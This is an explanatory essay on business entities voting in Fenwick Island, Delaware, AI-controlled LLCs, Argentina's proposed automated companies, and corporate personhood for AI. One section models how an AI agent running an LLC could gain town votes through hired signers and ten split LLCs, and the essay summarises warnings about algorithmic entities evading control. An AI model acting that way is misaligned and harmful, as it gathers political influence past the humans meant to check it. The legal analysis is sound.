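Karsnitz does not hold that entities have a right to vote because they are legal persons. He says he need not decide whether the constitution requires their votes or forbids them. But his opinion starts by asking what a person is and later cites the statutory definition, so it is easy to read as though legal personhood settled the matter. *‘The stuff of science fiction’*, a report by the public broadcaster WHYY, summarises his answer this way, saying that Delaware corporate law recognises business entities as persons.

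The definition of "person" in a statute on LLCs cannot settle who may elect a town council. The statute defines a trust as a "person" so that the trust can, for example, own a share of an LLC. The drafters were writing about business, and nothing suggests that they meant the definition to apply to town elections. It also covers entities from outside Delaware, to which Fenwick Island gives no vote.

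The town also does not treat legal personhood as enough to give a human a vote. A ten-year-old or a Canadian who owns a cottage there cannot vote. But if either of them puts the cottage into a Delaware LLC, the LLC can vote as long as an adult American casts the ballot. The charter's age and citizenship requirements apply to the person who holds the LLC's power of attorney, not to its owners.

A different weakness of Karsnitz's test of equality is that it works only after somebody has decided who the voters are. If a town gave every boat in its harbour a vote, to be cast by its captain, each boat's vote would count as much as each human's, so the election would be equal in his sense. Most people would still object that boats should not have votes. "One person/entity, one vote" similarly assumes that entities belong in the electorate, which is what the ACLU disputes.

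His better reason for the ruling was the presumption in favour of the legislature. Delaware's statutes leave voter eligibility in most towns to the town charter, and the General Assembly approved Fenwick Island's. On that view, entities vote there because lawmakers chose to let them, and their legal personhood only makes it possible to put them on the roll. This fits concession theory, and it means the state can take the vote away.

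### The arguments on appeal

The ACLU appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June 2026. It argued that the clause on free and equal elections protects the "political efficacy" of people's votes, meaning their power to produce a government that answers to them. Delaware added the clause to its constitution in 1792, modelled on Pennsylvania's. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that the state's clause bans diluting votes by drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The town replied that that ruling has little to do with Fenwick Island, which has only one district.

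The ACLU also cited Delaware's declaration of rights of 1776, which gave the vote to every freeman with "a permanent common interest with, and attachment to the community". A freeman is a human, so the text supports limiting the vote to people. But a family that has owned a beach house for sixty years could also cite it to claim a permanent interest in the town, even if the family lives elsewhere in winter.

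The ACLU says Delaware has particular reason to worry, because in 2024 it had more than 2.1 million active business entities, while 518,330 people voted in its general election. The comparison exaggerates the immediate danger, since very few of those entities own property in any given town, but it does show how easy it is to form an entity.

Town of Fenwick Island's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) argues that entities vote because they own property, not because they are entities. A company without property in the town has no vote. The brief also argues that the ACLU's distinction between human and artificial voters is meaningless because "only human beings actually cast ballots".

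ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) answers that whoever casts an entity's ballot owes the entity legal duties, so the vote belongs to the entity. The charter's wording supports the ACLU, since the power of attorney authorises someone to cast "its vote". The person who casts the ballot is in the same position as a corporate elector's representative in Hong Kong. The town's lawyers also undermine their own argument when they describe owners as "having votes cast on their behalf".

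The town has a better argument about harm. Courts have mostly applied vote dilution to districts of unequal size and to maps that weaken the votes of a racial group or a party. The ACLU has not shown that entities vote as a bloc or have different interests from residents. If a trust votes as its family would have voted, it is hard to say whose influence it has reduced. The ACLU replies that, at this stage of a lawsuit, it needs only a plausible account of how the interests of entities and residents might differ. A hotel might want a noisier main street than its neighbours do.

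If anything is wrong with entity voting, dilution may not be the best way to describe it. Suppose a town let visiting Canadians vote, and they had the same opinions as everyone else. Many residents would still say that the visitors should not help choose the council. That objection is about membership and does not depend on who won. The ACLU comes close to it when it writes that the right to vote belongs to people, but it has had to argue dilution because courts recognise that as an injury.

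The town also disputes the ACLU's standing (its right to bring the case). It says the ACLU has named no resident whose vote lost value, and that a general complaint about how a town runs its elections belongs with the legislature. It points out that the ACLU is itself a corporation. The ACLU says it is suing for its members in Fenwick Island, and that only the humans who live there are injured.

### Family trusts

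According to the town's brief, the vast majority of the registered entities are trusts rather than businesses. The mayor, Natalie Magdeburger, told the local broadcaster CoastTV that many are family or marital trusts set up for estate planning. In a typical case, a couple might transfer their beach house to a trust so that their children can inherit it without a court process, and go on using the house as before.

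A couple in that position may even lose a vote by using a trust. If they live in Baltimore and own the house in their own names, each appears to qualify as a property owner, so they have two votes. A trust that owns the house has only one. If entities could not vote, the couple would have none, merely because they followed a lawyer's advice about inheritance. It would be unfair to call the trust's vote a corporate takeover of the town.

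But a town can protect these families without giving entities a vote. Karsnitz cites the charters of two nearby resorts, Rehoboth Beach and Dewey Beach, under which someone who created a trust and also manages it can vote as an individual property owner. If Fenwick Island had adopted this rule instead, the couple could still vote and the hotel could not. The town's lawyers list both resorts among the places that allow voting on behalf of entities, but the voter in both is a human.

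Magdeburger also defended the wider principle in a statement published by BMF, the town's law firm, saying that an owner "who pays taxes and is subject to our ordinances should have a say". Her argument about ordinances is the all-subjected principle, and her argument about taxes resembles the old Swedish case for basing votes on taxes. Neither argument fits the charter very well. A Maryland company that owns a shop in Fenwick Island pays the same taxes and obeys the same ordinances as a Delaware company, but cannot vote. A waiter who drives in for summer shifts must also obey the ordinances and has no vote either.

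### Water districts and towns

American law lets companies vote in some public elections, mainly for special districts, which are local bodies with a narrow job such as supplying water. The leading case is *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1973. The district stored and distributed water for farms in California's Central Valley. Only landowners could vote for its board, and they had one vote for each $100 of their land's assessed value. Four corporations farmed 85 per cent of the land, and one of them, the J. G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes, enough to choose a majority of the board. The district's 77 residents had no vote unless they owned land.

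The Court upheld this by six votes to three. Since the 1960s, it had required bodies with general powers to give each resident an equal vote in their elections. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the water district was an exception because it had a limited purpose and its work affected landowners far more than anyone else. The district provided no schools, housing, roads or police, and it charged its costs to the land in proportion to the benefits.

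Justice William Douglas replied in dissent that floods affect everybody who lives in their path. When high water threatened the area in 1969, the board refused to divert it into a neighbouring lake basin where Boswell leased farmland, and land in the district flooded. Douglas called the arrangement "a corporate political kingdom undreamed of by those who wrote our Constitution".

In *Ball v. James* (1981), the Court extended the exception to a much larger body, an Arizona district that stored water and sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in and around Phoenix. Landowners there had one vote per acre. The Court upheld the system five to four. It reasoned that the district could not pass laws governing people's conduct, tax property in general, or run ordinary services such as schools and sanitation, and that selling electricity did not make it a government.

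Fenwick Island's council can make rules that bind everyone in the town, including residents who own no property, and the ACLU's complaint describes its powers as general. *Salyer* and *Ball* concerned special districts, not towns, so they offer Fenwick Island little support. The town's lawyers list other states that let entities vote locally, but most of the laws they cite concern special districts or the annexation of land.

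That does not make Fenwick Island's system unlawful. Residents in the two Supreme Court cases complained that they had no vote or too few votes, whereas every registered resident of Fenwick Island has a full vote and the complaint is about the addition of other voters. Lower courts disagree about how strictly to review rules that add voters. In 1986 a federal court in Maryland required the town of North Beach to show a compelling reason for letting nonresident owners vote, and found that it had none. Nonresident owners made up 11 per cent of North Beach's voters, about the same share as entities in Fenwick Island. Other courts have required only a rational basis, and in 2009 Delaware's attorney general called the precedents for this easier test "overwhelming".

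Towns can also fail the easier test. In 1989 a federal court ruled against Chattanooga, Tennessee, because its charter gave the vote to people who owned only a trivial amount of property there and had no substantial interest in how the city was run. In 1997 a federal appeals court upheld nonresident voting in Mountain Village, a Colorado ski resort that excluded artificial entities and required each voter to own at least half of a property. The judges thought these limits prevented owners from dividing up property to gain votes. Fenwick Island has neither limit, so it is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than Mountain Village was. The town objects, however, that the ACLU never made a claim under federal law in the trial court.

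In a brief supporting the ACLU, the campaign group Free Speech For People (2026) makes the federal argument that the right to vote belongs to citizens, not economic interests. If the courts accepted this for town elections, the amount of property an entity owned would not matter.

### HB 430 and the paused appeal

On 30 June 2026 Delaware's General Assembly passed House Bill 430, a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would let only natural persons vote in any election in the state, including town elections. Its main sponsor in the Senate, Kyra Hoffner, said the right to vote belongs to the people, "not property records or corporations that register here".

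The amendment is not yet law. Delaware amends its constitution without a popular vote, but two successive General Assemblies must each approve the change by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The next General Assembly begins work in January 2027, and the town's lawyers suggest it could act before that year's August election. The ACLU notes that legislators have often left such votes until the last month of a two-year session, which would mean June 2028. It also notes that an earlier amendment on postal voting passed in one General Assembly and failed in the next.

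Both sides have tried to use the bill in court. The town argues that nobody would need to amend the constitution to forbid the practice if it were already forbidden. The ACLU answers that legislators sometimes write down an existing right, as they began to do for same-sex marriage in the same session. Neither argument should carry much weight, because what legislators believed in 2026 is poor evidence of what a clause from 1792 means.

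The appeal became less urgent when the town cancelled its August 2026 election because too few candidates stood, so no entity voted that year. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the case on 23 September, according to a timeline from ACLU of Delaware, and stayed the appeal on 13 November. Bouthier (2026) reports in *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* that the pause delays any ruling on whether entity voting is constitutional. The charter remains in force, so if the town holds a contested election in August 2027 before either the court or the legislature acts, Fenwick Shores will be able to vote in it.

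## Companies run by AI: existing law, Argentina's proposal and American bans

Legal scholars have argued for years that software could run an American company. In 1986 the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company called Personless Corporation, and Reyes (2021) retells the story in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. The company makes small widgets, grows and sells shares to the public. Later it buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen thought this would barely change its legal position. It could still own property and enforce contracts, and it would have to keep its own promises.

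Personless Corporation also supports political candidates who favour its business, both before and after the last human leaves. Only part of the reasoning in *Citizens United* protects this support. The argument that a corporation exercises its members' right to speak fails, because this company has no members. But the argument based on voters' interest in hearing the speech still applies, since Justice Powell held that the worth of speech to voters does not depend on its source. To stop Personless Corporation from buying advertisements, a court would have to explain why this source is different.

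### How software could control an LLC

Dan-Cohen's story would be hard to carry out with an ordinary corporation. Delaware, for example, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible because their owners, called members, can decide almost everything about how the company works in a contract called the operating agreement.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described in 2014 how someone could use this freedom to put software in charge of a company. Suppose a programmer forms an LLC to run a car park and is its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions about prices, repairs and spending. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members. When she resigns, the company has no members, but it still owns the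 car park and must still follow the program's decisions.

The program has no legal rights, but it determines how the company uses its rights. If a driver breaks the barrier, the program can have the company hire a lawyer and sue. It can also have the company rent a second site, borrow money or pay a lobbyist. Bayern argues that software can get most of the practical benefits of legal personhood this way without any legislature granting it.

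The obvious difficulty arises after the programmer resigns. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, because it isn't on the model law's list of rules that members may not change. Delaware's statute supports his argument less well, because it dissolves an LLC that has no members unless somebody joins within a set period.

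Bayern's alternative for such states is for the programmer to set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then resign from both. Each company would have a member, but no human would own either. Less elegantly, the programmer could stay on as a member and sign away her power to interfere. That company would have a human owner on paper, but software would still make its decisions.

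### Whether courts and registries would allow it

Some lawyers, including Matthew Scherer in a 2018 article, doubt that the law permits what Bayern describes. An operating agreement is a contract among members, so once an LLC has no members, it is unclear who is bound by the agreement or who could enforce it. Legislators who wrote rules for LLCs without members were probably thinking of the weeks after an owner's death, and a judge could refuse to let an LLC operate that way permanently.

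Bayern replied in a 2019 essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, that critics who predict what courts will do are often really arguing about what the law ought to be. American judges usually enforce business statutes as written, including those governing LLCs, even when the result is odd. But a company with no humans would give them an unusually strong reason to look for an exception. The version with a powerless human member seems much safer, because it looks like an ordinary company from outside.

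Registry officials would be unlikely to notice either version, because they do not normally see a new LLC's operating agreement. They check its name, its fee and its local agent for receiving legal papers. Delaware also requires each LLC to give that agent the name of a human contact, but the contact can be an employee or a hired representative with no control over the company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

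Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, found Bayern's argument convincing and alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warned that companies without human controllers would probably prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A person who launders money through a company risks prison, a threat that would not deter a program. The program could also trade and accumulate wealth under the company's identity without anyone realising that it was software.

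LoPucki doubted that governments could stop AI from running companies. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to another state or country if the rules change. States also compete for registration fees, so one that banned such companies might only lose business to other states.

Much of this danger comes from secrecy, which human criminals already exploit through shell companies. Better records of who controls each company would help against both criminals and software. They would help less against software if the named controller were a real person who followed all the program's instructions.

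### Laws for businesses run by code

Reyes reports that several US states had changed their business law by 2021 to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Vermont created a legal form for blockchain-based LLCs in 2018. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Wyoming followed in 2021 with a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. The original version of the law let a DAO register as "algorithmically managed" if its programs could be updated.

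Most DAOs are not run by AI. Their members typically vote with digital tokens they hold, and the program carries out the result. Members wanted a legal form mainly because the law might otherwise make each of them liable for all of the DAO's obligations. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes a federal ruling in California that a DAO could be treated as a general partnership, whose partners have no limited liability.

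Reyes complains that scholars who study personhood for AI rarely talk to those who study personhood for companies, although businesses run by code raise questions about both. She wants the law to look at how a particular system works and who depends on it. That makes sense for DAOs, since one whose program only counts members' votes could register under the same statute as one whose program sets the company's strategy.

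### Milei's non-human corporations

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan to invite "non-human corporations" into the country. *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*, in the Buenos Aires Times, describes these as entities run entirely by AI agents or robots. Milei also promised to keep AI unregulated, and hoped to do for Buenos Aires what Dutch merchants had done for Amsterdam in the seventeenth century.

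At the end of May, Argentina's government had sent Congress a bill to rewrite company law. The new companies could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal person would be the company, not the AI, much as in Bayern's scheme.

The bill covers two kinds of company, which news reports often confuse. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, explained the difference to senators, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*. An automated company is a type of corporation managed by software or robots. *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) quotes the bill's definition, which requires that the company need no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation.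 The company must also put the word "Automated" in its name, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval.

The other kind is a DAO with its own set of rules. The draft requires its administrators to be human. Stanciuc adds that it needs a human promoter, who sets it up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That liability ends once the company is properly registered and doesn't cover later debts.

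Suppose an automated company's delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. The company would have to pay, but if it had little money and no insurance, the pedestrian might get nothing. Victims of underfunded companies run by humans have the same problem, though they can sometimes sue a manager who was personally careless. An automated company might have no manager, and the pedestrian would have to show that whoever built or supplied the software was at fault. In June, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) said the most delicate legal point in the bill was how to attribute and prove intention and responsibility when no humans operate the business.

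The government gave way on part of this in August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the responsible party could be a natural or a legal person, and the wording was not yet settled. Bullrich promised "human" control, but she also suggested that the management body include at least one legal person competent to supervise automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so one automated company might supervise another unless the final text rules it out.

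The Senate was not due to debate the bill before the second week of September, and on 27 September Pessarini reported that it was still in committee.

The proposal is about commerce and would not give these companies a vote. They could still have political influence, because Argentina has allowed companies to donate to election campaigns since 2019. An automated company would be a kind of corporation, so it could presumably donate unless Congress made an exception. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has similarly warned about companies "lobbying politicians, suing you in court" with no human behind them.

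### The Future of Life Institute's criticism

The passage from Harari appears in *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Mark Brakel opposes any legal personhood for AI, including Milei's version. His most practical objection is that it would shield companies from liability. A firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it go bankrupt if something went wrong.

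Firms already do this with subsidiaries, as Brakel acknowledges. But a subsidiary has directors, who may refuse to approve something reckless because they could be sued or prosecuted themselves. An AI entity might remove that restraint. Brakel doubts that fines or the threat of being switched off would replace it, since nobody knows whether either would deter an AI as prison deters a person.

He also argues that AI differs from everything the law has treated as a person before, because it can be copied. A developer could make thousands of near-identical systems overnight, all with the same interests, and "one person, one vote" rests on the assumption that nobody can mass-produce persons. Companies already strain that assumption, because people can form so many of them. But a human cannot easily run a thousand companies at once, each with its own paperwork and plausible reasons for a decision,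 whereas software could.

Brakel is less convincing when he separates the "thin" personhood of companies from the "thick" personhood of citizens. He counts free speech, like the vote, as part of thick personhood, but American companies already have free speech rights. This strengthens his warning that AI systems could flood public debate at almost no cost and sue to overturn rules such as labels on AI-generated content. An AI system that controlled an American company could try both without a new kind of personhood.

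The public seems to agree with Brakel's conclusion. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several state legislatures have acted on this view. In 2022 Idaho prohibited personhood for AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota changed its general definition of "person" to exclude AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, lakes, plants, the weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

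None of these laws clearly covers an ordinary LLC that an AI controls. When Utah registers an LLC, it grants personhood to the company, which Utah's law does not forbid. A court that enforces a contract the company made through its software is recognising the company's rights, just as it would if the company had sold a drink through a vending machine. North Dakota's definition is especially clear on this, because it includes organisations as persons in the sentence before the one that excludes AI. Utah also has a separate statute that has let DAOs become legal persons since January 2024.

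A judge could read the bans more broadly, reasoning that a company with no humans in it is in effect an AI registered as a company. That reading would be easiest to defend in a case about one of Bayern's LLCs without members. It would be much harder to apply to a company whose human owner has agreed to follow a program's decisions, and courts would have to decide how much a company may rely on software before it counts as an AI rather than a company.

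Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar an AI system from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would void any such appointment. It would also deny AI personhood and the ability to own property. Legislators in Missouri and Oklahoma also filed bills against AI personhood for the 2026 session.

Founders could get around even Ohio's bill in two ways. They could give a human the title of manager and have that person approve whatever the software proposed, or they could form the company elsewhere, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its management. LoPucki's warning about companies that move to friendlier states applies here.

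Montana's Initiative 194 would restrict an AI-run company more effectively, at least in politics, although its sponsors were not aiming at AI. It would stop every "artificial person" from spending on elections, so nobody would have to find out who or what makes a company's decisions.

### An AI-run LLC in Fenwick Island

The town of Fenwick Island gives entities a vote, which makes it a test of how much an AI could do through an ordinary company. No court has considered such a case, so what follows is an inference from the town's charter, the rules that Karsnitz quotes and Delaware's company law.

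Suppose a founder forms a Delaware LLC, gives it enough money for a beach house, and signs an operating agreement that lets an AI agent make all the company's decisions. She remains a member, to avoid Delaware's rule on companies without members, but gives up her power to overrule the agent. In February the agent has the company buy a house in the town.

| Condition for a vote | Would it stop the LLC? |
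|---|---|
| The voter is a natural person or an artificial entity | No, an LLC is an artificial entity |
| The entity is from Delaware | No, the founder formed it there |
| It owns property in the town by 1 March | No, if the purchase is complete by then |
| It registers to vote | No, though a human may have to sign the forms |
| It gives someone a notarised power of attorney | No, but a human must sign for the company |
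| That person is an American citizen aged 18 or over | No, the company can hire one |
| Each entity has one vote | No, but it limits this LLC to one |

The power of attorney is the most serious obstacle, because a program cannot appear before a notary. The operating agreement could solve this by naming a human officer, who could be the founder, to sign whatever documents the agent approves. If she refused to sign, the company might have to sue her, which would be slow and might not succeed before August.

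The company must then find an adult American to cast its ballot. Under the charter, the ballot belongs to the entity, and someone who acts under a power of attorney normally has to follow lawful instructions. A prosecutor might object that paying a person to vote a certain way is bribery. The company could answer that this person, like an employee sent to vote on a hotel's behalf, is casting the company's vote and not selling her own. If the ballot is secret, she could ignore her instructions without the agent finding out.

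She could also refuse to act, and so could the officer, the notary or the seller of the house. These people are the main protection against an AI-run voter in Fenwick Island. But none of them has to know that software runs the company, and none has a duty to ask. They would see an LLC buying a beach house, which is common in Delaware.

The agent could get around the limit of one vote per entity by dividing ownership of the house among ten LLCs, which the charter apparently allows, giving it ten votes. A human could do this too, but would have to maintain ten sets of records and ten registrations. An AI agent could do most of that work for little money, and ten votes could decide a close race in so small a town.

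The town could tighten its rules by requiring a minimum share in a property, or by making each entity name a human who controls it. A law like Utah's would not help in Delaware, because the voter would still be an LLC. House Bill 430 would stop the scheme if the next General Assembly approves it, but it would also take the vote from Fenwick Shores and the family trusts, whoever makes their decisions.

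## Whether corporate personhood is a good model for AI

An AI system that controls an LLC can use the company's rights, but it has none of its own. Some lawyers would give AI systems their own legal status, modelled on the corporation's. A system could then own money and owe debts in its own name without becoming a citizen. Others think the history of corporations is a reason not to give AI systems this status.

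### Granting rights one at a time

The corporate model is attractive mainly because a legislature can grant some rights without the rest. Lawrence Solum, a law professor, took this approach in a 1992 article, asking separately whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing someone else's property, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. According to Quartz, Solum's objections to an AI trustee included its inability to handle unforeseen events that call for human judgement. Constitutional rights raised different questions, about consciousness, intentions and moral worth. An AI might therefore qualify as a trustee long before it qualified for a right to free speech.

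Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, argued in 2024 that American law has never had a single definition of a person, and that a sentient AI might need rights like those of humans or of corporations. But she thought corporate personhood would probably be inappropriate for a sentient being. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that Solum rejected the analogy between AI and corporations because corporations seemed to him to depend on humans' rights and property.

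Matthew Scherer, who later doubted that software could lawfully run an LLC, made an economic case for the model in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016). He compared AI developers to investors before limited liability. People who could lose their houses over a company's debts would invest only in firms they could watch closely, so firms stayed small. AI developers face a similar risk, because a company that sells a defective product is usually liable even if it was careful, and a learning system keeps changing after the sale. Scherer expected developers to respond by limiting what their systems could learn. Making each system a separate legal person, with limited liability for its makers, might remove that incentive. His worry looks weaker now than it did in 2016, since developers have built far more capable systems without that protection.

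A better argument for the corporate model is that it avoids the problem of identifying an AI system. A chatbot may run on servers in several countries, and its developer may update it so often that nobody can tell whether it is still the same system. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that the document creating the new legal entity can state which software, hardware and outputs the entity is responsible for.

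They also mention a possible benefit for safety. In a pilot scheme, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude money to cooperate with safety work, and paid by donating to a charity it chose. Such offers might be more credible if Claude could hold assets itself. Peter Salib, Simon Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel have proposed corporate-style personhood partly so that humans and AI systems can make economic bargains.

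### What the package would contain

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for paying for any damage they caused. An open letter from 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts objected, and later EU proposals dropped the idea. Alexander and colleagues describe a similar proposal that would let an AI own assets and carry insurance, but give it no constitutional rights and little freedom to make contracts.

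A cautious legislature could combine these ideas as follows.

| Right or duty | In the package? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own money and property | Yes | It needs assets to pay its debts |
| Make contracts | Yes, perhaps only of certain kinds | It needs them to trade and buy insurance |
| Sue, and answer lawsuits | Yes | Victims can claim from it directly |
| Carry insurance or hold a minimum sum | Required | Otherwise a victim might win and get nothing |
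| Spend on elections or lobby | No | It can trade without doing either |
| Vote or hold office | No | Corporations almost never can |
| Continue to exist against the state's wishes | No | The state created it and can dissolve it |

Alexander and colleagues, however, include free speech among the rights that an AI's corporate person might have, because American corporations already have it.

### How commercial rights can grow

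Ehrett (2026) warns that personhood for AI could expand as corporate personhood did. Corporations first had the powers listed in their charters and later gained rights to free speech and religious freedom. The warning appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank.

The corporate precedent supports this warning only in part, since American corporations still have no privilege against self-incrimination and almost never vote. But the Supreme Court based the political rights they gained on the Constitution, so legislatures cannot repeal those rights by ordinary legislation. If a state made AI systems legal persons and barred them from spending on elections, a court could strike down the ban while the systems remained legal persons. Montana's lawsuit over Initiative 194 may show how much control a state keeps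 over the political powers of the legal persons it creates.

Ehrett also expects AI personhood to increase developers' political power. A few companies control most of the computing power behind the best models. He argues that if they closed those models to the public and used them to flood the internet with their own opinions, the First Amendment would probably protect them. That danger is real, but it comes from rights the companies already have and would exist without AI personhood.

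His other argument does depend on AI personhood. If the law recognised an AI as a person for its own sake, someone would have to represent its interests. The developer owns the hardware it runs on, so Ehrett thinks the developer would become its guardian. A company could then oppose a safety rule on behalf of its supposedly vulnerable AI as well as its shareholders. A legislature could appoint an independent guardian instead, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River by creating bodies of Māori and government representatives. But that guardian might know little about the system beyond what the developer disclosed.

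### Who pays when an AI causes harm

Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. The reason can be instrumental, meaning that personhood is useful, as it is for companies, or inherent, meaning that the thing deserves it, as humans do. He argues that most states could give AI systems personhood, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

His main objection to the instrumental case is, like Brakel's, that personhood could shield the people responsible. If a self-driving car were a legal person but owned nothing, a cyclist it injured could win a lawsuit and still get nothing. This could happen because the model limits makers' liability, which Scherer saw as its chief benefit. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate personality when its owners use it for fraud, but seeking compensation this way is slow and uncertain.

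Alexander and colleagues reply that a worker's legal personhood does not excuse the employer. If a delivery driver injures somebody on the job, the victim can usually sue the firm. A law could make developers liable for AI persons in the same way, so AI personhood need not protect developers from liability. But if the developer remains fully liable, a victim gains little from being able to sue the AI as well, and the developer loses the protection that made AI personhood attractive to it.

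Trade does not require AI personhood either. As Chesterman notes, American law already recognises contracts that software makes for its users and treats the software's mistakes as the user's own. Instead of granting AI personhood, he would require developers to keep their systems traceable, supervise them and set money aside for potential harms. He would also allow ordinary corporate structures for AI if necessary, as long as any limit on liability was transparent.

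For more advanced systems, Chesterman sets out four options. States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, or make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let AI systems act for humans in fields such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name. Or they could agree on an international charter, so that no country grants or refuses recognition in a way that unsettles the others. Letting AI act only on a human's behalf would keep most of the commercial benefits of the corporate model, with a human or company still liable for what the system did. This arrangement would not help if no human could supervise the system.

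### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

AI companies have begun to claim free speech protection for what their systems produce, and the claim does not depend on AI personhood. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, alleging that its chatbots had pushed him to it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Ehrett, its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects all speech "regardless of source, including speech by non-human corporations".

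This is close to Justice Powell's reasoning in the 1978 *Bellotti* case that the worth of speech to the public does not depend on who produced it. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that Character.AI also argued that users, as listeners, have a right to receive the chatbots' words, and compared the chatbots to video game characters, which courts have protected.

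Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, she accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". The parties settled before a higher court could decide whether it was. Mondaq contrasts her ruling with one earlier that year in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where a Georgia judge took a more favourable view of a chatbot's output.

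OpenAI has used a similar defence in Florida. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI also has defences unrelated to speech. In a suit over the same shooting, it told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* described the litigation against OpenAI as in its early stages.

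Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to challenge a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images of people. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis condemn such software but call the law far too broad. In a legal dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic claims that forcing it to build tools it finds unconscionable would compel it to speak. If Anthropic wins on that ground, the company, not Claude, will hold the right not to be compelled to speak.

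The free speech argument based on listeners' rights does not seem to imply AI personhood, though Ehrett thinks free speech defences of chatbots imply something very close to it. A user's right to read a chatbot's answer gives the chatbot no rights, just as a reader's right to buy a novel does not make the novel a person. But listeners' rights could limit regulation in much the same way as rights for chatbots would. Suppose a state forbade chatbots to recommend candidates in the month before an election. If a chatbot's reasons for preferring one candidate would help voters decide, *Bellotti* suggests that the state cannot ban them merely because software wrote them.

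Barthold (2026) welcomes that result in *AI and the First Amendment*, arguing that AI output is speech and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. Salib replies that nobody expresses anything through a model's text, so there is no speech to protect. Powell did not have to consider this objection, because the bank's managers in *Bellotti* meant what they wanted to publish. The listener argument explains why the source of speech should not matter, but does not settle whether words that nobody meant are speech.

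At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned that governments will want to control the opinions people get from chatbots. But she rejected both the view that all AI output is speech and the view that none of it is, and said that only some of what developers do is expressive. A developer that instructs its chatbot to defend free trade is expressing a view through it. It is much harder to find anyone's view in advice that the developer neither wrote nor foresaw.

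### An AI may have no members

A corporation acts through humans, most of whom can vote. An AI system may have an owner, a developer and millions of users, but none of them is a member of it as a shareholder is a member of a company. Chesterman thinks the comparison with corporations fails here, because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to humans, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to its makers.

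An AI without members has a weaker claim to political speech than a corporation with members. Like Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation, it could not claim to be exercising its members' free speech, so its claim would have to rest on listeners' right to hear it or on a right of its own.

Giving a corporation a vote could count its members twice, since they may already vote as individuals. An AI without members would avoid this problem, but its developer might bring it back by influencing how the AI votes. A shareholder can only vote on who runs a company, whereas a developer can retrain a model until it prefers a different party. A developer with a thousand voting AI systems could have far more influence over their votes than any parent or employer has over a human's.

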